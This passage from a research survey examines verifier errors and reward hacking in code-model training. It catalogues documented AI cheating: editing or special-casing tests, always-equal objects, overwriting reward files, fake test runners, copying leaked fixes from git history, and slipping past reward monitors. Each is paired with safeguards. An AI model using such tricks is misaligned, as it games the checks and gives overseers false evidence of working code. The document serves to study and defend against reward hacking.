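Suppose a policy writes two correct algorithms, one fast and one slow, equally often. If the verifier accepts the fast one 30% of the time and the slow one 90% of the time, the slow one earns three times as much reward, so training will tend to make it more common.

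Studies of mathematics training show that false rejections affect what models learn. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most had been rejected because the checker couldn't handle differences in language, format or notation. Fixing these errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another study, a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. A policy that learns to write the annotations a sound verifier needs is adapting in much the same way, but annotations are a more useful thing to require.

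Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, try to correct for errors of both kinds. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − m on average, and a wrong one earns a. If the verifier's reward is r, the corrected reward

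(r − a) / (1 − a − m)

averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With a = 0.1 and m = 0.2, an accepted answer earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14.

Their other method adjusts the training updates and needs only m. To estimate m during training, a small language model rechecks some of the rejected answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 10% was enough. When the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the run scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With ordinary verifiers, the correction added between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

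For a sound verifier, a is zero and the formula becomes r / (1 − m). If m is the same for all correct programs, the correction scales every reward equally, so it doesn't change which programs training favours. To counter a bias against programs that are hard to prove correct, a trainer would need a separate estimate of m for each kind of program.

Ma and colleagues address this more directly. They first train a model on annotation repair, then freeze it and use it as a proof specialist while another policy learns to write programs. Whenever the policy submits a program, the specialist writes new annotations for it. The verifier and audit check both versions, and the better score counts. In 165 of 1,589 held-out episodes, the policy's own version failed and the specialist's version passed.

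This can reverse false rejections without giving up soundness, because the verifier still makes the final decision. If a language model could overturn rejections by itself, the policy might learn to fool it. With the specialist, the policy completed 93.5% of DafnyBench code generation tasks, compared with 88.7% without it. On SWE-Proof, the figures were 100% and 87.5%.

### What false acceptances cost

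In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues study when random verifier errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. In their model, the outcome depends on J, the verifier's acceptance rate for correct answers (1 − m) minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones (a). The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so J = 1 − m, which can't be negative, and random errors can't reverse learning. If the verifier rejects every correct answer, J is zero and there is no reward to learn from.

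False acceptances can harm training more than false rejections, even when J is the same. In coding experiments with J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Longer training may not make up the difference. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small models trained on school mathematics problems with errors added to the rewards stayed less accurate than with clean rewards, even with much more computing power.

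The effects of errors that follow a pattern are harder to predict. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that such errors can delay learning, stop it early or destroy the policy's accuracy, and that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts which will happen. The experiment in which a policy learned to write the word "python" comes from this study. In another run, a flaw that earned reward only half the time did not cause this damage, because the policy gained too little from using it.

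Moya and colleagues identify two reasons why wrong answers can take up a growing share of the accepted ones. First, wrong answers contribute to training in proportion to how common they are, so the more of them the verifier accepts, the more strongly training reinforces them. Second, learning to avoid rejected answers may also make accepted wrong answers more likely. For example, a model that learns the right output format will use it in wrong answers too. This second effect can also make accepted wrong answers less likely, and if it is strong enough, their share of accepted answers shrinks.

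They also prove that a method needs information about correctness that is independent of the verifier's verdicts to guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct answers. The verdicts would be the same if the correct and wrong answers swapped places, so an update that helps in one case would hurt in the other.

Their own method gets this information by auditing accepted answers. It calculates a change to the policy that would make known errors less likely, then removes any part that would affect the overall acceptance rate. In their model, if the audits cover all the errors the policy makes, each reduction in accepted errors brings an equal increase in correct answers. In the digit-replacement experiment, auditing every accepted answer left 97.2% of answers correct, only slightly more than auditing a quarter of them.

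That experiment deliberately made cheating easy, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests a weak reward that people use in practice. The study uses 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a collection with about three tests per problem. Zhang trained one group of models with these tests as the reward and another with about 105 extra tests per problem. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, all starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang fixed the main analysis and its success criteria in advance.

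The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to what the models learned. On held-out problems, the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Results were similar for two other model families.

The weak tests rewarded bad code. Among 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, Zhang judged 47.6% to be definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. But such programs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang could predict where the problem would occur by sampling 16 programs per task before training.

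The two experiments probably had different results because Moya and colleagues' model could use the same trick on every prompt, copying a hint, and 30% of the examples in its initial fine-tuning already did so. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were separate mistakes on separate problems, so rewarding one didn't teach the model a general way to cheat. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find one.

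### Who writes the specification?

The same reasoning applies to benchmarks, which also judge code mostly by running tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that coding benchmarks should include tasks that require a proof.

Rice's theorem applies to proof checkers as much as to tests, because both are algorithms, although the paper cites it as a limit on tests but not on proofs. The paper describes the advantage of proofs more accurately as "sound acceptance, not complete decision".

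*SWE-Proof* gives more direct evidence that tests miss errors. Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks. Ma and colleagues then had a language model search for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the project's own fix. Patches survived this search on only 58.2% of tasks, so nearly a third of the patches that passed the tests behaved differently from the project's fix on some input.

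The difficulty of writing proofs is now a much weaker objection to such benchmarks than it used to be. When Amrollahi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on 189 small Lean tasks, the models produced correct programs with complete proofs on only 15% and 19% of them. For more than half the tasks, the program passed the tests but the model could neither prove nor disprove that it was correct. By contrast, when Opus 4.8 had the right specification, it produced a verified program and a matching patch that passed the tests on 93.6% of tasks in the Lean version of SWE-Proof.

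Someone still has to write that specification. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote specifications, with a median length of 28 lines, for six bugs in popular Python libraries. They chose these six from about twenty attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that didn't hold in the rest of the project.

Even the successful specifications were only partial. One covers a buggy function that should list the derangements of a sequence, the reorderings that leave no item in its original place. The specification requires that if the function accepts a reordering, no item is in its original place. This distinguishes the faulty code from the fix, but used in training, it would give full reward to a function that rejects every reordering. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that their specification allows this.

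Models make a similar mistake when they write specifications. Only 56% of the specifications Opus 4.8 wrote for SWE-Proof tasks passed an audit. The others were usually right about the functions they covered but left out other behaviour that the bug report required. Having the model write and prove its own specification didn't help it fix bugs. Its patches passed the tests on 84% to 86% of tasks, about the same as without a specification, compared with 94% to 96% when it received a correct one. Part of that gain came from learning which code to change, but a correct specification still added 6.9 points over that information alone.

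Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a specification has to be written only once, because every later model can use it, and they want human experts to review each one before it enters a benchmark. A training run that uses a task thousands of times can likewise reuse one specification. Wilf and colleagues could let a model write specifications without such a review because theirs only had to provide practice, so it didn't matter whether anybody wanted the resulting programs. A reward for fixing the bugs that users report needs specifications that match the reports. Keeping the project's tests as well is sensible, since they can catch behaviour that the specification leaves out.

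## Do the reward hacks seen in practice come from undecidability?

The reward hacks seen in practice mostly don't come from undecidability. Documented hacks of code rewards have four main causes: tests that cover too little, programs that can interfere with the grader, solutions left where a model can find them, and requirements that nobody wrote down. Better tests and ordinary security measures can expose or block most of these hacks. They can't supply the missing requirements, but a machine that solved undecidable problems couldn't either.

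A verifier can always store a list of known hacks, so the fair test is whether a trainer could have written a suitable check before knowing which program the policy would write.

### Tests that cover too little

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early example from GenProg, a system that repaired programs by imitating evolution. Given the task of sorting a list, GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, because the verifier checked only that the output was in order. The full specification for sorting also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, and checking this would have caught the hack.

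The gaps are less obvious in real repair tasks. In Rajan's audit, a passing patch is an exploit if it behaves differently from the reference fix, usually the project's own. To compare the two, a language model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the script runs on both versions. One exploit checked whether either of two particular test functions was calling it, and changed its behavior only if one was.

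The comparison also keeps correct patches from being counted as hacks. Rajan's attacker, a model asked to write patches that cheat, at first seemed to have succeeded on 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. When a stronger attacker hadn't seen the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were that fix.

Rajan ran the same comparison on 873 test-passing attempts that had been used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the task description mentions. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a different order of results. The 19.4% include the 6.9% mentioned earlier, 60 attempts that a language model judged to be wrong. A second model agreed on 56 of those and judged 32 others to be wrong,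 so the true figure may be anywhere from about 6% to 10%. No person has checked these labels. One of the wrong patches checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

A larger search of the same data brought the number of wrong fixes to 324. A short script exposed each one by getting a different result on an input from the task description, so finite checks were enough to find them all. For 290 of them, Rajan's pipeline also produced a permanent test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails.

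Such tests are hard to write. When a language model wrote tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. Adding those failing tests to a reward would have replaced false acceptances with false rejections. Another model then judged whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the "yes" verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. By the judge's verdicts, the new tests in one run had repaired seven of eight tasks, but they had repaired only one. A trainer can avoid most of these mistakes by running every new test on both the reference fix and the exploit.

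Thin tests also inflate benchmark scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. Other leading models lost 15 to 19 points. Some of the loss may come from new tests that are too strict, but Rajan's results suggest that much of it comes from wrong solutions that the original tests accepted.

Hiding some tests from the model is a common precaution. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and withheld up to 30% of each problem's tests. On clearly stated problems, every wrong program that stored the answers failed at least one withheld test. But three wrong programs that relied on a rule of thumb passed them all, because the withheld tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

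A different kind of second check can work better. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing a logic rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the answers: train0 goes east, train1 goes east, and so on. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only that the rule gave the right answer for each train. GPT-5-mini did this on none of 1,000 tasks at low reasoning effort and on more than 80 at high effort.

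The second check gives every train and car a new name and runs the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works, but a rule that just lists the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each verifier. With the original verifier, the two scores separated about halfway through the 500 training steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

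Renaming doesn't make the verifier sound. A rule that fully described every eastbound train without using names could pass both checks, and the measured gap would not reveal it. The experiment also covers only one kind of puzzle. Still, the check takes little compute, it always gives an answer if each run has a time limit, and a trainer could have thought of it without seeing a hack.

Undecidability plays a part in these reward hacks. If an algorithm could quickly decide whether two programs behave identically, a trainer with a reference fix would hardly need to choose test inputs. But correctness is decidable for programs that always halt and take only two 64-bit integers, and even these have far too many possible inputs to run them all. Trainers would still have to choose a few, and would sometimes choose badly.

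### Access to the grader

Some models change the test instead of the program. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the task description. For example, a test might require a program to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so the model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of similarly altered self-contained programming problems.

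The models used four methods: editing the tests, writing special cases for them, counting calls so that the same input gives different answers, and returning an object that compares as equal to everything. A grader can easily block most of these by restoring the original tests before scoring, running each test in a fresh process, and comparing printed text instead of objects made by the program. Special cases are harder to block if the model can see the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, though it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

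The instructions also affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On one set of contradictory tests, a stricter prompt reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%. On another, letting it stop and report a faulty task reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. Rice's theorem doesn't explain either change, because the verifier stayed the same.

These rates come from tasks that nobody could pass honestly, so they don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports rates of "unearned passes" for newer models on regularly maintained benchmarks, mostly between 0% and 4%. The highest is 8.33%, for GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, but that is only 4 cases out of 48.

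A grader that runs a model's code has to assume that the code may be hostile. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, present a benchmark in which an agent keeps extending its own code over 5 to 15 steps. While building it, they attacked their own graders and added a safeguard after each successful attack. These are some of the attacks:

| Attack | Result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A background process writes a perfect score to the reward file | Step passed | The score travels through a channel the agent can't write to |
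| A fake test runner reports that every test passed | Step passed | The grader's own test runner loads first |
| A program reads the expected outputs from the disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | The program runs without permission to read them |
| A program stores its outputs and reuses them when an input repeats | 194 times faster, compared with 38 for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |
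| A program runs the official compiler, hidden in a compressed file | Step passed | The grader scans all files, including compressed ones |

No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will try to overwrite the reward file. A grader doesn't need this prediction, because the operating system can refuse the attempt when it happens. One permission setting therefore stops infinitely many programs from overwriting the file, and it is a standard precaution that a trainer could take before seeing any attack.

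Agents may also investigate the grader themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviewed OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how they were scored.

### Leaked solutions

A model can also pass by finding an existing solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes three cases from training and evaluation. In the first, the model used the version-control program Git to display the published fix for a bug in Django, a web framework. In the second, it was supposed to write a function but copied it from a folder left over from an earlier build. In the third, it found the missing code in a parallel source folder. The developers then deleted the Git history that revealed fixes, the leftover files and the duplicate folders.

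Copied code may be correct. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to how the model obtained the code, because that isn't a property of the function the program computes.

The most detailed data come from the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon*. The team had already removed later commits from each project's history and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in its model's training attempts:

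| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
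| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Retrieving a solution was the only shortcut associated with a much higher pass rate than average. The team concludes that its earlier precautions had removed much of the benefit of the other shortcuts. That is plausible, but the figures are only correlations. A model that is already failing may be more likely to tamper with a test, which would make the pass rate low even if tampering helped.

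The team next added a monitor to the training process. It examined each attempt's commands, network use and edited files for known patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, and reduced the reward when it found one. The following results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
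| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The rise in clean passes is impressive, but the monitor that labels passes as clean was also used in training. If the model learned a shortcut the monitor doesn't detect, those passes would also count as clean. The total pass rate fell by 7.7 points, much less than the 28-point fall in hacked passes, so the model replaced most of its known shortcuts with other solutions that passed. Many of these were probably legitimate, but only a check independent of the monitor could confirm that.

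Judging such behaviour after the fact is difficult. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models rebuild a program without seeing its source code. When three of the stronger models had internet access, nine language model judges found, by majority vote, cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, usually because the model had looked up the source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. Turning off internet access prevents this kind of cheating without anyone having to recognise it.

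Leaks can raise a benchmark score by several points. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Multilingual under stricter conditions, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.16% to 82.03%. Cursor says its own model's ordinary score on a related benchmark reflects both coding ability and access to known fixes.

Developers have to search for leaks because they turn up in unexpected places. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that building a project with the correct patch applied can leave behind files that reveal the solution. Its developers use a "hack agent" to search each training environment for remaining leaks before training. This finite search may miss a leaking file or network connection, but a trainer who knows about the leak can remove it.

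### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Some tests enforce a requirement that isn't in the task. One problem used by Gabor and colleagues gives a whole number N and asks for numbers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. When N is 1, every A works with M = 1, but the tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1). A model can hardly pass without storing that answer.

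Nine of the 154 problems had faults of this general kind, and agents cheated on them far more often:

| Agent | Stored answers on 145 clear problems | Stored answers on 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

The second column of results covers only four, three and two cases, but the contrast is large. It is also debatable whether storing an arbitrary answer that the tests require is a hack.

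A better verifier for this problem is easy to write. It checks that A^N − 1 is a multiple of M and that, for every prime p that divides N, A^(N/p) − 1 is not. This is enough because the positive values of n for which A^n − 1 is a multiple of M are exactly the multiples of the smallest one. The check takes a fraction of a second and accepts every valid pair, so the fault lay in the tests, not in any limit on computation.

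In other tasks, the missing information is unavailable. The Qwen Team found repair tasks whose instructions were a few words long or referred to a private Slack conversation. In some, the tests checked something unrelated to the request. Rajan found two training tasks with unrelated tests, where a patch that ignored the reported bug would still have earned full reward. Trainers can discard such tasks. When the Qwen Team did, its model improved on two of three benchmarks and stayed about level on the third.

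Users' wishes are also often unclear in ordinary work. The Qwen Team analysed conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and found that 56.6% of the reasons for negative reactions were errors in carrying out the work and 21.1% were misunderstandings of what the user wanted. Users want web pages to look good, among other things, but no test suite defines exactly what that means. Judges that looked only at code and screenshots rewarded longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the running page avoided that problem, though it still relied on a model's judgment.

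Vague intent and undecidability are different obstacles. An undecidable question has a definite answer for every program, but no algorithm can find that answer in every case. When intent is vague, as with the chore scheduler, nobody has settled what the question is, and more computing power can't settle it. Someone would have to ask the users what they want, and they might not have decided.

### Does the list of fixes ever end?

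Each fix described above is finite, but another may always be needed. The Qwen Team argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and that the verifier must therefore keep changing along with the policy. After each stretch of training, an automated reviewer read recent attempts, and any new shortcut that kept recurring was added to the team's monitor's list of patterns.

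There is good evidence that one round of repairs is often not enough. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tests whether models can write faster code for graphics processors. After correcting the speed comparison and adding hidden tests, its developers reviewed 453 programs that still appeared correct and faster, and confirmed six more hacks. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits on 23. In Rajan's first audit, switching to a stronger attacker had more than doubled the share of hackable tasks.

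However, the Qwen Team's experiment compares training with an evolving monitor to training with none, so it doesn't establish that the monitor had to change. A third run, with the list of patterns fixed at the start, would have separated the benefit of monitoring from the benefit of updating the list. The late decline in clean passes without a monitor shows only that the unmonitored reward became less reliable during training.

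Newer models also don't always find new weaknesses. In Cursor's tests, newer and more sophisticated models hacked far more often than older ones, but GPT models didn't show the same increase. Some graders also resist determined attacks. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Rajan told an agent to study each grader and try at least three kinds of attack, and it passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. The agent had only an hour per task, so this doesn't prove that the graders are secure.

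How long the list gets depends partly on the kind of fix. A filter for specific suspicious commands catches only those commands, and a scan for copied code can miss a copy that has been altered in a new way. But removing write permission stops every program from changing the reward file, and a sound verifier never accepts a program that breaks its specification, however capable the policy becomes. So the Qwen Team's claim is too strong as a statement about all rewards, although it may well be true of rewards based on ordinary tests and model judges.

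Trainers can also do much of the search for verifier bugs before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends attacking the verifier with generated answers first, instead of training a model and then looking for hacks. It gives the example of a verifier that treats a program's printed output as evidence that the program is correct, a bug that a short search can find.

The remaining fixes are more urgent if training makes the hacks more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, that training is robust to wrong answers the verifier accepts and that training amplifies them. The experiments in the previous section support each account under different conditions, so a trainer can't safely assume that a rare hack will stay rare.

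Moya and colleagues proved that no one can tell from the training record how many accepted answers are wrong, so someone has to keep checking a sample by other means. This is the best general argument for continued checking, and it would hold even if every program were short and every property decidable.
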